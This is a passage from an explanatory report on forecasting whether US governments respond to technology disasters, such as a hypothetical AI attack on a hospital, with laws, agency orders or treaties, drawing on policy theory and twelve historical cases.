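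A single probability covering several types of government response omits information that clients need. In August 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). That 35% could come almost entirely from the chance of an executive order, which the next president can revoke, or it could include a substantial chance of a statute, which only Congress can repeal. An insurer pricing a ten-year policy would treat those two situations very differently.

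### Adoption, enforcement and effect

Congress can pass a law that is never enforced or that does no good when it is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives an example of poor enforcement, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. The institute sees a similar risk in a proposal for mandatory federal testing of AI models before release. The testers could not block a model, and developers could release it if the testers missed their deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's staffing.

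Adopted measures can also fail in court. State of AI Report's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* tracks a forecast that the president would issue an executive order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. The president signed an order in December 2025, but the second half of the forecast depended on how quickly the courts ruled. If the forecast had been split into two questions, the first would have been resolved as soon as the president signed the order.

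A response's effect is the hardest part to score. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 US experts because it was uncertain which measures work. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a portfolio of questions, combining some that resolve cleanly but may matter less with others that matter a great deal but are hard to resolve. For the hospital attack, forecasters could be asked whether the statute will pass within 24 months, whether an agency will bring an enforcement case within two years of its passage, and whether a panel of experts, named in advance, will judge after five years that the statute has made a similar attack less likely.

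### The chance of the event and the chance of the response

The running example is a conditional forecast. It gives the probability of a law if the attack happens and leaves open how likely the attack is. Suppose, with imaginary numbers, that the chance of such an attack during 2027 is 10%. The chance of a qualifying law by the end of 2029 is 30% if the attack happens and 12% if it doesn't. Then:

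- attack and law: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%
- no attack, but a law anyway: 0.90 × 0.12 = 10.8%
- a law by either route: 3% + 10.8% = 13.8%

Each of these figures is the correct answer to a different question. An insurer planning for the aftermath of an attack needs the 30%, while an AI company estimating its future legal costs needs the 13.8%. The 3% is low because attacks are rare, so it does not imply that Congress would ignore one.

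This mistake is easy to make with real forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters to find informative questions about AI risk. One question combined an AI disaster that kills more than a million people by 2050 with a global response that experts judge ineffective. Forecasters with strong track records put it at 6% on average. We can't tell from that figure whether they expected a 10% chance of the disaster and a 60% chance of a poor response to it, or a 60% chance of the disaster and a 10% chance of a poor response.

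A 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, produced forecasts closer to the kind needed in the hospital example. Participants estimated a 30% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. Only five or six people on average answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the numbers as authoritative.

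The definition of the catastrophe is a bigger problem. A disaster counted only if a head of state, minister or similar official from one of five major powers publicly expressed concern about it. The condition therefore included a rung of the ladder, and the 30% did not cover disasters that every government ignored. A minor incident could also qualify if one minister was worried enough to mention it. The hospital example avoids both problems by defining the event only by the harm it does.

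### Whether the shock caused the law

If Congress passes an AI law a year after the attack, it might have passed one anyway. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed mandatory federal testing of powerful models in autumn 2025 (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed a set of pending and planned bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, already had 11 co-sponsors and would require incident reports and independent audits. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, in an election where 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

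The people drafting a law may attribute it to a different event than a forecaster would. In September 2026, after several cyber incidents involving AI agents, senators were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, repeats an account from people who knew of the talks that the main motive was an AI researcher's resignation and his warning about human extinction. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory rules in the same week. If the bill had passed, it would have been included in counts of both laws that followed cyberattacks and laws that followed resignations.

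The forecaster therefore has to choose between forecasting that a law will follow the attack and claiming that the attack raises the chance of a law. The first claim is true if Congress enacts the statute before the deadline, but the second requires a comparison with what Congress would have done without the attack. In the imaginary numbers above, the chance of a law is 30% with an attack and 12% without one, a difference of 18 percentage points. This difference is the effect of the attack only if years with and without one are otherwise alike, and they may not be. An attack is more likely if AI agents are becoming more capable and companies are deploying them carelessly, and these trends could lead Congress to act even if no hospital were hit.

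Abaluck argues that forecasts of what would change under a different course of action are in principle more useful for decisions. They are also impossible to score directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues faced this problem when an expert suggested asking about an AI disaster that leads to strong coordination between the United States, China and other countries. Their checkable version asks whether, by 2050, there is an international body that verifies AI standards, includes both countries, has a budget of at least $20 million and is led by people who understand extreme AI risks. That version would resolve "yes" even if the body resulted from diplomacy without any disaster.

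The running example uses "a law follows". A count of past cases can inform this version, which is enough for an insurer who needs to know what the law will be. Someone deciding whether to draft a bill now, ready for a future disaster, needs the other version. They can estimate it roughly by comparing forecasts for the same law and deadline made just before and just after a shock. This understates the shock's effect a little, because the earlier forecast already includes some chance of a shock.

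### Scoring the forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. (Some platforms add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) If a forecaster gives the hospital statute a 25% chance, the score is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if Congress passes it and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if Congress doesn't.

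RAND's crowd forecast 1% and scored 0.0001, which is nearly perfect. Someone who assumes that Congress never passes anything would have forecast 0% and scored even better, so one result cannot show whether a forecaster understands Congress or always predicts that Congress won't act.

A well-informed forecaster will often score worse than a less accurate one on a single question. Suppose the true chance of a law is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 10%. If no law passes, which happens 70% of the time, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so the less accurate forecaster wins. After ten independent questions with the same odds and forecasts, the better forecaster would be ahead 62% of the time, tied 23% and behind 15%.

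The results on the seven rungs after one attack would be correlated, because the same election or determined committee chair could affect most of them. If the attack never happens, the forecasts can't be scored. For rare catastrophes, Abaluck suggests forecasting smaller, more frequent events in the same format. For government responses, that means asking about each new minor AI incident, using the same ladder and deadlines.

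## Which similarities between cases affect the response

The hospital attack resembles both a computer virus and a boiler explosion, but each resemblance is useful only if it affects how officials respond. Almost every case a forecaster might collect involves a dangerous technology, so that similarity can't distinguish the shocks that led to laws from those that led to no government response.

Similar disasters can get different responses. Earthquakes and hurricanes can both destroy towns, but Birkland (2005) points out in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* that the United States has had a national programme to reduce earthquake damage since 1977 and one for windstorms only since 2004. Even a single shock can lead to different responses. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) compares US banking and asset management in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis and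 finds that the strictness of reform varied. He attributes this to regulators' ideas about the purpose of regulation, combined with concerns about reputation.

Political scientists and legal scholars have several theories about why governments act after some shocks but not others. They built these theories mostly to explain past decisions, so a forecaster also needs to ask what an observer could have known before the government acted.

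### Problems, proposals and politics

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think need action. The policy stream contains proposals, which civil servants, academics, legislative aides and interest groups draft and revise, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream contains elections, party control, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the public mood.

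A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon gives a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who put time and effort into a proposal and try to connect it to a problem while the window is open.

In Kingdon's theory, a technology shock immediately changes the problem stream (the problems officials pay attention to), but a bill must still be written and a hostile committee chair may still be in place. A law is therefore more likely if somebody had already written a workable proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch. They also note that many windows for major change open but most close unused, so an open window doesn't justify putting the chance of a law above 50%.

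The theory is more useful for explaining laws than for forecasting them. Once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and if no law passes, the analyst can usually name something that was missing. In the week after the hospital attack, a forecaster could check whether a bill existed and who controlled Congress, but not whether the public mood would last or the sponsors would compromise.

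Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this weakness to the theory's origins in the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide exist separately and combine unpredictably. Kingdon's framework therefore lists ingredients but gives no probabilities. Howlett et al. (2016) argue that it must also be revised to cover what happens after officials have taken up an issue and formulated options, the stage that determines whether a bill becomes law.

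*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven landmark US financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020. It finds reactions to unpredictable events and policy entrepreneurs whose proposals changed substantially before becoming law, but no pattern of Congress responding to crises. The role of entrepreneurs fits Kingdon's emphasis on them, but the changes to their proposals suggest that an existing draft is a poor guide to the final law's contents. The study can't show how much a draft raises the chance of a law, because all seven proposals passed.

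### Why some disasters get more attention

Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely noticed events that move a problem up the political agenda. In his model, the attention a disaster receives depends on its media coverage, deaths and damage, geographical scope, the number of groups that speak up about it, and those groups' attitude to existing policy.

The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland thinks this is mainly because a large professional community of engineers and seismologists pressed for a national earthquake programme, while hurricane specialists were few and had little influence. Earthquakes also strike without warning, so people dread them more. The big American earthquakes repeatedly hit California, which became practised at turning their lessons into law. Protection against earthquakes relies mainly on engineering, whereas protection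 against hurricanes often means unpopular limits on where people can build. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 was the exception. It exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and Florida then changed its codes and set up a catastrophe fund.

Birkland's *After Disaster* extends the comparison to oil spills and nuclear accidents. The best-known spill, from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989, fits both his account and Kingdon's. Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. Well-organised groups for and against nuclear power already existed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Opponents could cite the accident as proof of danger, but because it caused no immediate deaths, supporters could cite it as proof that the safety systems worked.

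Forecasters can observe parts of Birkland's model early. They usually know the deaths and damage within days, and the media coverage and number of groups speaking up within weeks. But the model explains attention rather than legislation, so it's more useful for forecasting whether legislators will hold hearings than whether they will pass a law.

Birkland's evidence on laws also has a serious gap, because it doesn't show how often earthquakes lead to them. He lists 16 earthquake laws and programmes, most of them Californian, and matches them to earlier earthquakes. Some of the laws came soon after, such as the Field Act on school buildings, which California passed in the year of the 1933 Long Beach earthquake. But he links the federal programme of 1977 partly to an earthquake in Alaska 13 years earlier, and two Californian laws of 1986 to one in Mexico City. Almost any safety law in California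 will come after some earthquake. To estimate how often a law follows, a researcher would have to start from the earthquakes, including those after which nothing changed.

### Long stability broken by sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), try to explain why policy stays much the same for decades and then changes abruptly. While few people pay attention to an issue, a small group of specialists, officials and companies manages it and shares a favourable view of it. When attention increases, it usually also becomes more critical. The favourable view breaks down, outsiders get involved, and changes that had seemed impossible can happen quickly. A focusing event is one of several things that can start this process.

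On this theory, most shocks should lead to very little government response and a few to a great deal. Baumgartner and Jones later found this pattern in US government budgets, where most items barely changed from year to year but very large changes were much more common than in a bell curve. A forecaster who averages past responses may therefore expect a moderate one, which could be the least common outcome. Estimating a separate probability for each rung of the ladder avoids this mistake.

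The theory suggests looking at how opinion was moving before a shock, although it doesn't identify which shock will cause the large change. In Baumgartner and Jones's account of American nuclear power, press coverage had turned negative years before Three Mile Island, so the accident accelerated an existing decline. Someone forecasting the response to the hospital attack could check whether coverage of AI companies had been getting more hostile, but there is no tested rule for turning such a trend into a probability.

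### Alarm that reinforces itself

Public alarm can be out of proportion to the danger. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the finding that people judge a risk partly by how easily they can think of examples. After a vivid event, people who know little about the danger adopt what others seem to believe, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall and doubts harder to voice. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and the people who try to start or steer one availability entrepreneurs.

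The main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised a campaign that reached national television. The state health commissioner declared an emergency, the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency. In 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, although other scientists later discredited the study. Polls showed that 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to clean up such sites.

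Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody has shown Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. If they are right, a major law can pass without confirmed deaths or even a well-established cause. But the case also supports Kingdon, since the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting an ambitious law on waste sites before the publicity began. We can't tell from this one case whether the alarm would have produced a law without that draft.

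Carter declared an emergency at Love Canal in August 1978 and signed the Superfund law in December 1980, 28 months later. A question with the same 24-month limit as the hospital example would also have resolved "no" here, even though Love Canal is now a standard example of a shock leading to a law.

Cascades are hard to forecast before they start. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that small events can make a huge difference and that researchers can't always identify those events, even afterwards. They also note that the same social pressure can suppress concern about a serious danger. Their theory is more useful for updating a forecast once alarm is spreading. For example, a forecaster could raise the probability of a law if the story stays on front pages for months, sceptical experts fall silent, and politicians in close races compete to respond.

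### From cosmetic gestures to new agencies

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Shock*, collect ten case studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stricter standards and reorganised government institutions. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a presentation from before the book came out, lists five things that distinguish significant change from cosmetic change:

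- how much the government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked
- how severe the harm was, and whether there were clear villains and victims
- whether people thought that something similar could happen to them
- how persuasive a story advocates told about the crisis
- whether there had been several similar events, which add political pressure and give officials time to improve their ideas

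Whether people feel that a crisis could happen "to us" depends on shared risk as well as distance. After a nuclear accident, a distant country that runs the same type of reactor may react more strongly than a neighbouring country with no reactors. Shared earthquake risk may also be why Californian legislators responded to an earthquake in Mexico City.

Severity alone is a weak guide to how a government will respond. In 2010 the blowout at the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil, as Balleisen and colleagues recount in the book's *Introduction*. The Exxon Valdez spill was roughly a twentieth the size and nobody died in the grounding, but it led to a major statute. Balleisen lists Deepwater Horizon, with a question mark, as a possible case of limited or cosmetic change. The question mark is fair because the US government broke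 up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling.

A forecaster can't use the book to estimate how often crises lead to regulation. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen and colleagues explain that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to know how it happened rather than whether it would. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be crises that no significant regulatory change followed. They also mention the Acid Rain Program of 1990, a regulatory change with no preceding crisis.

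Hurricane Katrina shows how hard it is to classify government responses. Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency by law in 2006, which a researcher with a looser standard would count as a success.

Timing also matters. Balleisen notes that change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because establishing causes and designing and carrying out new policies takes time. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act less than two years after the panic of autumn 2008, but years later agencies were still writing the rules it required. For the hospital attack, a 24-month deadline may be long enough for Congress to pass a statute but too short for the new duties to take effect.

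### Five conditions for an international agreement

Treaties are on the top rung of the ladder and need the consent of several governments. A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and recent pandemics suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a crisis:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring countries together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
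- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly

There is a plausible reason why each condition would affect the response. For example, when the Chernobyl accident happened, the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, which would have been difficult if they had first had to create a forum.

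The table gives a rough classification of the main cases.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Ready solution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions in 1986 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
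| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic agreement in 2025, with no direct enforcement |

The cases are consistent with the idea that these conditions help, but they are poor evidence for any particular one. Three Mile Island lacked three conditions at once, so we can't tell which absence mattered. Every case had an existing institution, so the comparison can't show what happens without one. Four cases can cover at most four of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no conditions. The conditions were also inferred from these same cases, which were hand-picked partly because people often cite them in debates about AI. A fair test would apply the conditions to other crises.

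Two of the agreements also came about without all five conditions. Governments adopted the pandemic agreement despite a dispute over the origin of the virus and serious geopolitical tension. They signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shortly before scientists announced the measurements that firmly linked those chemicals to the hole over Antarctica. The five conditions may explain strong or fast agreements rather than agreements of any kind, but a forecaster would have to make that distinction before seeing the outcome.

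The SARS outbreak of 2003 raises a similar problem. Governments responded by revising the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding, instead of writing a new treaty. SARS therefore counts as a failure if the forecast question is about a new treaty, but as a success if it's about new binding duties.

Political alignment is especially hard to judge in advance. When Swedish workers detected radiation from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, the Soviet Union was still concealing the accident, and a forecaster that day would probably have judged alignment to be absent. A forecaster would probably have judged the ozone case the same way in 1985, because the Reagan administration was hostile to regulation in general. Both cases later became examples of alignment because governments did cooperate. Alignment can also depend on whether a solution is ready. The chemical company DuPont stopped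 opposing limits on ozone-depleting chemicals once it could profit from substitutes. Treating alignment and a ready solution as independent reasons to expect a treaty would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

### The comparison sheet

The sheet below lists ten features, based on these findings, that a forecaster can check for the target and every past case. The ratings in the last column are judgments about the evidence above, not measured effects.

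| Feature | Expected effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and damage | More attention and hearings; a smaller effect on statutes | Moderate for attention, weak for statutes: Deepwater Horizon was worse than Exxon Valdez |
| Identifiable victims and someone to blame | Stronger response | Weak to moderate: Love Canal and Balleisen's list |
| Clear cause | Stronger and faster response, especially for treaties | Weak: Congress acted on Love Canal despite doubtful evidence |
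| Existing regulator or international body | More agency action and faster treaties; unclear for statutes | Moderate for speed after Chernobyl, otherwise weak |
| Drafted proposal with active backers | Higher chance of a statute, and sooner | Moderate, the best on this sheet: Exxon Valdez, Love Canal and the earthquake programme |
| Industry position | Higher chance if leading companies accept or profit from rules | Weak: mainly DuPont |
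| Partisan alignment | Higher chance of a statute if its supporters control the necessary votes | Weak in these studies, although the mechanism is obvious |
| Strategic rivalry | Lower chance of a treaty | Weak and mixed: Cold War rivals cooperated after Chernobyl |
| Repetition | Stronger response, as pressure and experience accumulate | Mixed: earthquakes support it, mass shootings count against it |
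| Cross-border harm | Higher chance of a treaty; little effect on domestic law | Weak: a few hand-picked cases |

There isn't strong evidence for any feature, because almost all of these studies began with cases whose outcomes were already known. When describing a past case, the forecaster should use only what an observer could have known soon after the shock, and complete the sheet before looking up the response. Otherwise it's too easy to describe the politics as favourable in every case that ended in a law. The sheet should allow "unclear" as an answer.

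The 20 imaginary shocks in the hospital example show why the choice of feature matters. Suppose the forecaster now checks whether a relevant bill already existed when each shock happened:

| Type of shock | Bill existed | No bill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer systems | 1 law in 2 cases | 0 in 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Accidents in young industries | 3 in 7 | 1 in 1 | 4 in 8 |
| All shocks | 4 in 9 (44%) | 1 in 11 (9%) | 5 in 20 (25%) |

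In this data, computer attacks rarely led to laws mainly because a bill was seldom ready. When one was, the two types of shock led to laws at similar rates, 1 in 2 and 3 in 7. Several AI safety bills are already pending in Congress, so the 44% rate for shocks with a bill ready is more relevant to the hospital attack than the 8% rate for computer attacks, even though the attack resembles a computer virus. The bill itself may not have made the difference, though, because legislators tend to draft bills on subjects where they already expect support.

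A forecaster who tries every feature on the sheet will probably find one that seems to predict the response only by chance. Suppose a feature unrelated to the response is present in 9 of the 20 cases. The chance that it appears in at least 4 of the 5 cases that led to laws is just under 10%. With ten such independent features, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. The forecaster should therefore choose one or two features for the count in advance, starting with the drafted proposal, and leave the others for the experts to consider when they adjust the base rate.

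## Collecting past cases and counting what governments did

The 20 shocks in the hospital example are imaginary. To replace them with real ones, a forecaster first has to choose which past failures to include. Choosing them is the hardest part, because the failures that come to mind first are often the ones that led to laws.

### Why famous disasters make laws look likely

The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings are a standard example of a disaster that led to a law. In autumn 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking the elixir, a liquid form of a new drug for infections. Its maker had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. The following June, President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it.

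Other products had been hurting people for years without that result. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) quotes the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who said that dinitrophenol had killed and blinded patients, cinchophen had destroyed livers, and preparations of thyroid and radium had poisoned others. The FDA's history of the Act, *Part II*, adds an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman. The bill that became the 1938 Act was stuck in Congress all this time.

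A forecaster who starts from the Act and looks for its cause will find the elixir, and will count one shock and one law. Starting from a list of harmful products would give half a dozen cases, only one of which was followed by a law within months. A search that starts from laws would miss the others, although some of them did their damage too slowly to count as sudden failures.

An older version of the FDA's history says this was neither the first nor the last time a public health bill reached a president only after a therapeutic disaster. That may well be true, but like Birkland's list of earthquake laws, it starts from the laws and so leaves out disasters that didn't lead to one.

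The error this causes is called selection bias, and it can be large. Suppose, with imaginary numbers, that 100 shocks happened and laws followed 20 of them. Experts recall 80% of the shocks that led to laws but only 20% of the rest. They will list 16 of each, so the base rate will look like 50% when it is really 20%. In general:

odds of a law among remembered cases = true odds × (recall rate for cases with laws ÷ recall rate for cases without)

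Here the true odds are 1 to 4 and the ratio of recall rates is 4, so the remembered odds are even. Nobody has measured this ratio for technology shocks, so a forecaster can't correct the remembered odds by dividing by it.

### Fixing the entry rule first

The remedy is to write down which shocks qualify before looking at what governments did. The rule should mention only the shock itself. For the hospital example, it might admit every case that meets four conditions:

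- a technology failed, or somebody misused it, between 1930 and two years ago
- at least two people died, or people in at least three states lost an essential service
- a named national newspaper put it on the front page on three or more days in the first two weeks
- Congress had the power to regulate the technology

The rule excludes shocks from the past two years because the hospital question gives Congress 24 months to act. Congress still has time to respond to a shock from last spring, so counting it as a "no" would lower the base rate.

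The exact thresholds for including cases matter. A rule that required deaths would exclude the Exxon Valdez oil spill, along with one of the best-known laws passed in response to a shock, because nobody died in the grounding. The forecaster should set the threshold to include past shocks about as serious as the target, and keep it even if it excludes a favourite case.

The next step is to find a source that lists events whether or not governments responded to them. Histories of regulation are a poor choice because they usually begin with the regulations. Newspaper archives and accident investigators' files are better. Balleisen and colleagues recommend that governments set up standing expert agencies to find the causes of crises and propose reforms. Such agencies also help forecasters, because they open a file on an accident before anyone knows whether Congress will act.

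Ideally, one person then describes each shock, and a second person who has not seen the descriptions looks up the government's response. The second person has to check the statute book for the whole 24 months, including sections deep inside budget bills, before writing "none".

### Twelve American cases

The table below illustrates the method by applying the 24-month test to twelve shocks. They are not a random sample. They are on the list because they are familiar and varied, and an entry rule should prevent this kind of selection.

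A case passes only if a federal statute put at least one new safety duty on the industry whose systems failed. The lag runs from the month the danger became public in the United States until the president signed the statute. An executive act counts only if it was legally binding, which excludes inquiries and advice.

| Case | Became public | First binding federal executive act | First federal safety statute | Lag (months) | Bill already in Congress? |
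|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | October 1937 | Seizures of the drug, autumn 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | 8 | Yes |
| Thalidomide | July 1962 | None clear before the statute | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 10 October 1962 | 3 | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979 | Orders to shut similar reactors, May 1979 | Arguable: nuclear regulator's funding act, 30 June 1980 | 15 | Routine funding bill |
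| Bhopal | 3 December 1984 | None clear before the statute | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, 17 October 1986 | 22 | Renewal of the Superfund law |
| Exxon Valdez | 24 March 1989 | Closure of the port of Valdez, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 | 17 | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon | 20 April 2010 | Six-month halt to deepwater drilling, May 2010 | None within 24 months | – | Broader leasing bill |
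| Uber test-car death | March 2018 | None within 24 months | None within 24 months | – | Yes, mainly to ease testing |
| Cambridge Analytica | 17 March 2018 | Order and $5 billion penalty against Facebook, July 2019 | None within 24 months | – | Yes, on privacy |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 (first crash); 10 March 2019 (second) | Emergency directive to airlines, 7 November 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 27 December 2020 | 26 or 22 | No |
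| Colonial Pipeline | May 2021 | Pipeline security directive, May 2021 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, 15 March 2022 | 10 | Proposals only |
| East Palestine | 3 February 2023 | Clean-up order to the railway, 21 February 2023 | None within 24 months | – | No |
| CrowdStrike outage | 19 July 2024 | None known | None known within 24 months | – | No |

Official documents support the statute dates in the first three rows. The other nine rows give commonly reported dates, and anyone using them for a decision should first check them against the statutes and agency orders.

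Of the twelve cases, five pass, five fail, and two depend on how the forecaster codes them. The base rate is therefore between 5/12 and 7/12, or 42% to 58%.

Agencies acted more often than Congress. Eight of the twelve shocks led to a binding executive act within 24 months, and in seven of those eight the act came within about two months. The count of executive acts is more useful than the count of congressional acts to an insurer who mainly fears a sudden order to switch off a product.

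### The cases that ended in laws

Federal inspectors had a weak legal basis for seizing the elixir. Selling an untested poison was not an offence, so they accused the company of misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none. According to Ballentine, if the company had called it a "solution", the government could not have charged it with anything. The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons.

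The deaths' effect on what Congress did is less clear. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a legislative history, counts five years and one day between the first bill and the final vote, and finds that there was seldom reason in that time to doubt that some law would pass. Supporters were fighting to stop Congress from removing the strongest parts. The FDA's history credits the public outcry with getting the bill passed. The agency gained a lot of power from the Act and may prefer the more dramatic version, but the two accounts are compatible. The deaths probably made the law pass sooner and made it stricter, since Congress added the section on new drugs in response to them. The case counts as a "yes" for a question about whether a law follows a shock, but it is weak evidence that no law would have passed without one.

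Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In the United States, FDA officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it, but the manufacturer had already given it to about 1,200 doctors, and 17 American children were born with defects linked to it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been leading hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices and misleading advertising, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. After the scandal he reintroduced his bill with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed it unanimously.

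Kefauver was partly responsible for the three-month lag. As *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts, he told the press about the birth defects in July 1962 to revive his bill, which he later said had been losing momentum. The German doctor Widukind Lenz had announced his suspicion of the drug the previous November. Counting from that date gives a lag of 11 months, which still passes the test. But a bill's sponsor can help decide when a danger becomes a public shock. If sponsors often do this, lags will look short and existing bills will look more powerful than they are.

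Gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. The plant was owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In August 1985, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded with a law requiring companies to report the dangerous chemicals they store and release, 22 months after Bhopal and 14 months after Institute. We can't tell from a count of cases which accident mattered more.

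Congress passed the Bhopal law as part of a bill renewing the Superfund programme. The laws that followed the 737 MAX crashes and the Colonial Pipeline attack were sections of huge spending bills, and the Three Mile Island provisions were in a funding act. A researcher who searched only for separate safety acts would have missed four of the seven possible successes.

### The cases that did not

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the House of Representatives passed a bill on drilling safety in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. Two years later Congress passed a law sending most of the penalties to the Gulf coast. That law missed the deadline for being counted by about two months, and it would not have counted anyway because it dealt with money rather than safety.

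The response to the derailment of a train carrying toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, followed a similar course. Senators from both parties introduced a railway safety bill within a month, and a committee approved it, but the full Senate did not vote on it. A forecaster in spring 2023 would have had good reasons to expect a law, because the town had public sympathy, the culprit was clear, and a bill with support from both parties was advancing.

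In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests within days, but a state order doesn't count in a question about the federal government. Congress had bills on self-driving cars at the time, but they were designed mainly to get more such cars onto the road, so the death made them harder to pass. A forecaster who records that a bill existed should also note whether it would have tightened or loosened the rules.

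Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed new privacy requirements on it, but Congress passed no general privacy law.

The CrowdStrike outage is the closest of the twelve cases to the hospital attack in its practical effects. A faulty update to security software crashed about 8.5 million computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations. A company executive apologised to a House subcommittee, and the federal government did little more. By contrast, it acted quickly after the Colonial Pipeline attack, another recent computer failure on the list, in which criminals forced the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast. It issued a directive in under a month and enacted a statute in ten months.

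### How the arguable cases move the count

Three Mile Island is hard to code because Congress acted without passing anything that looks like a nuclear safety act. Fifteen months after the accident it passed *Public Law 96-295* (1980), whose stated purpose was to authorise money for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Shapar (1980), the NRC's chief lawyer, told its acting director in *Public Law 96-295, the NRC's FY 1980 Authorization Act* that the law also made "a number of substantive changes" to the laws governing the agency and gave it directions in specific areas.

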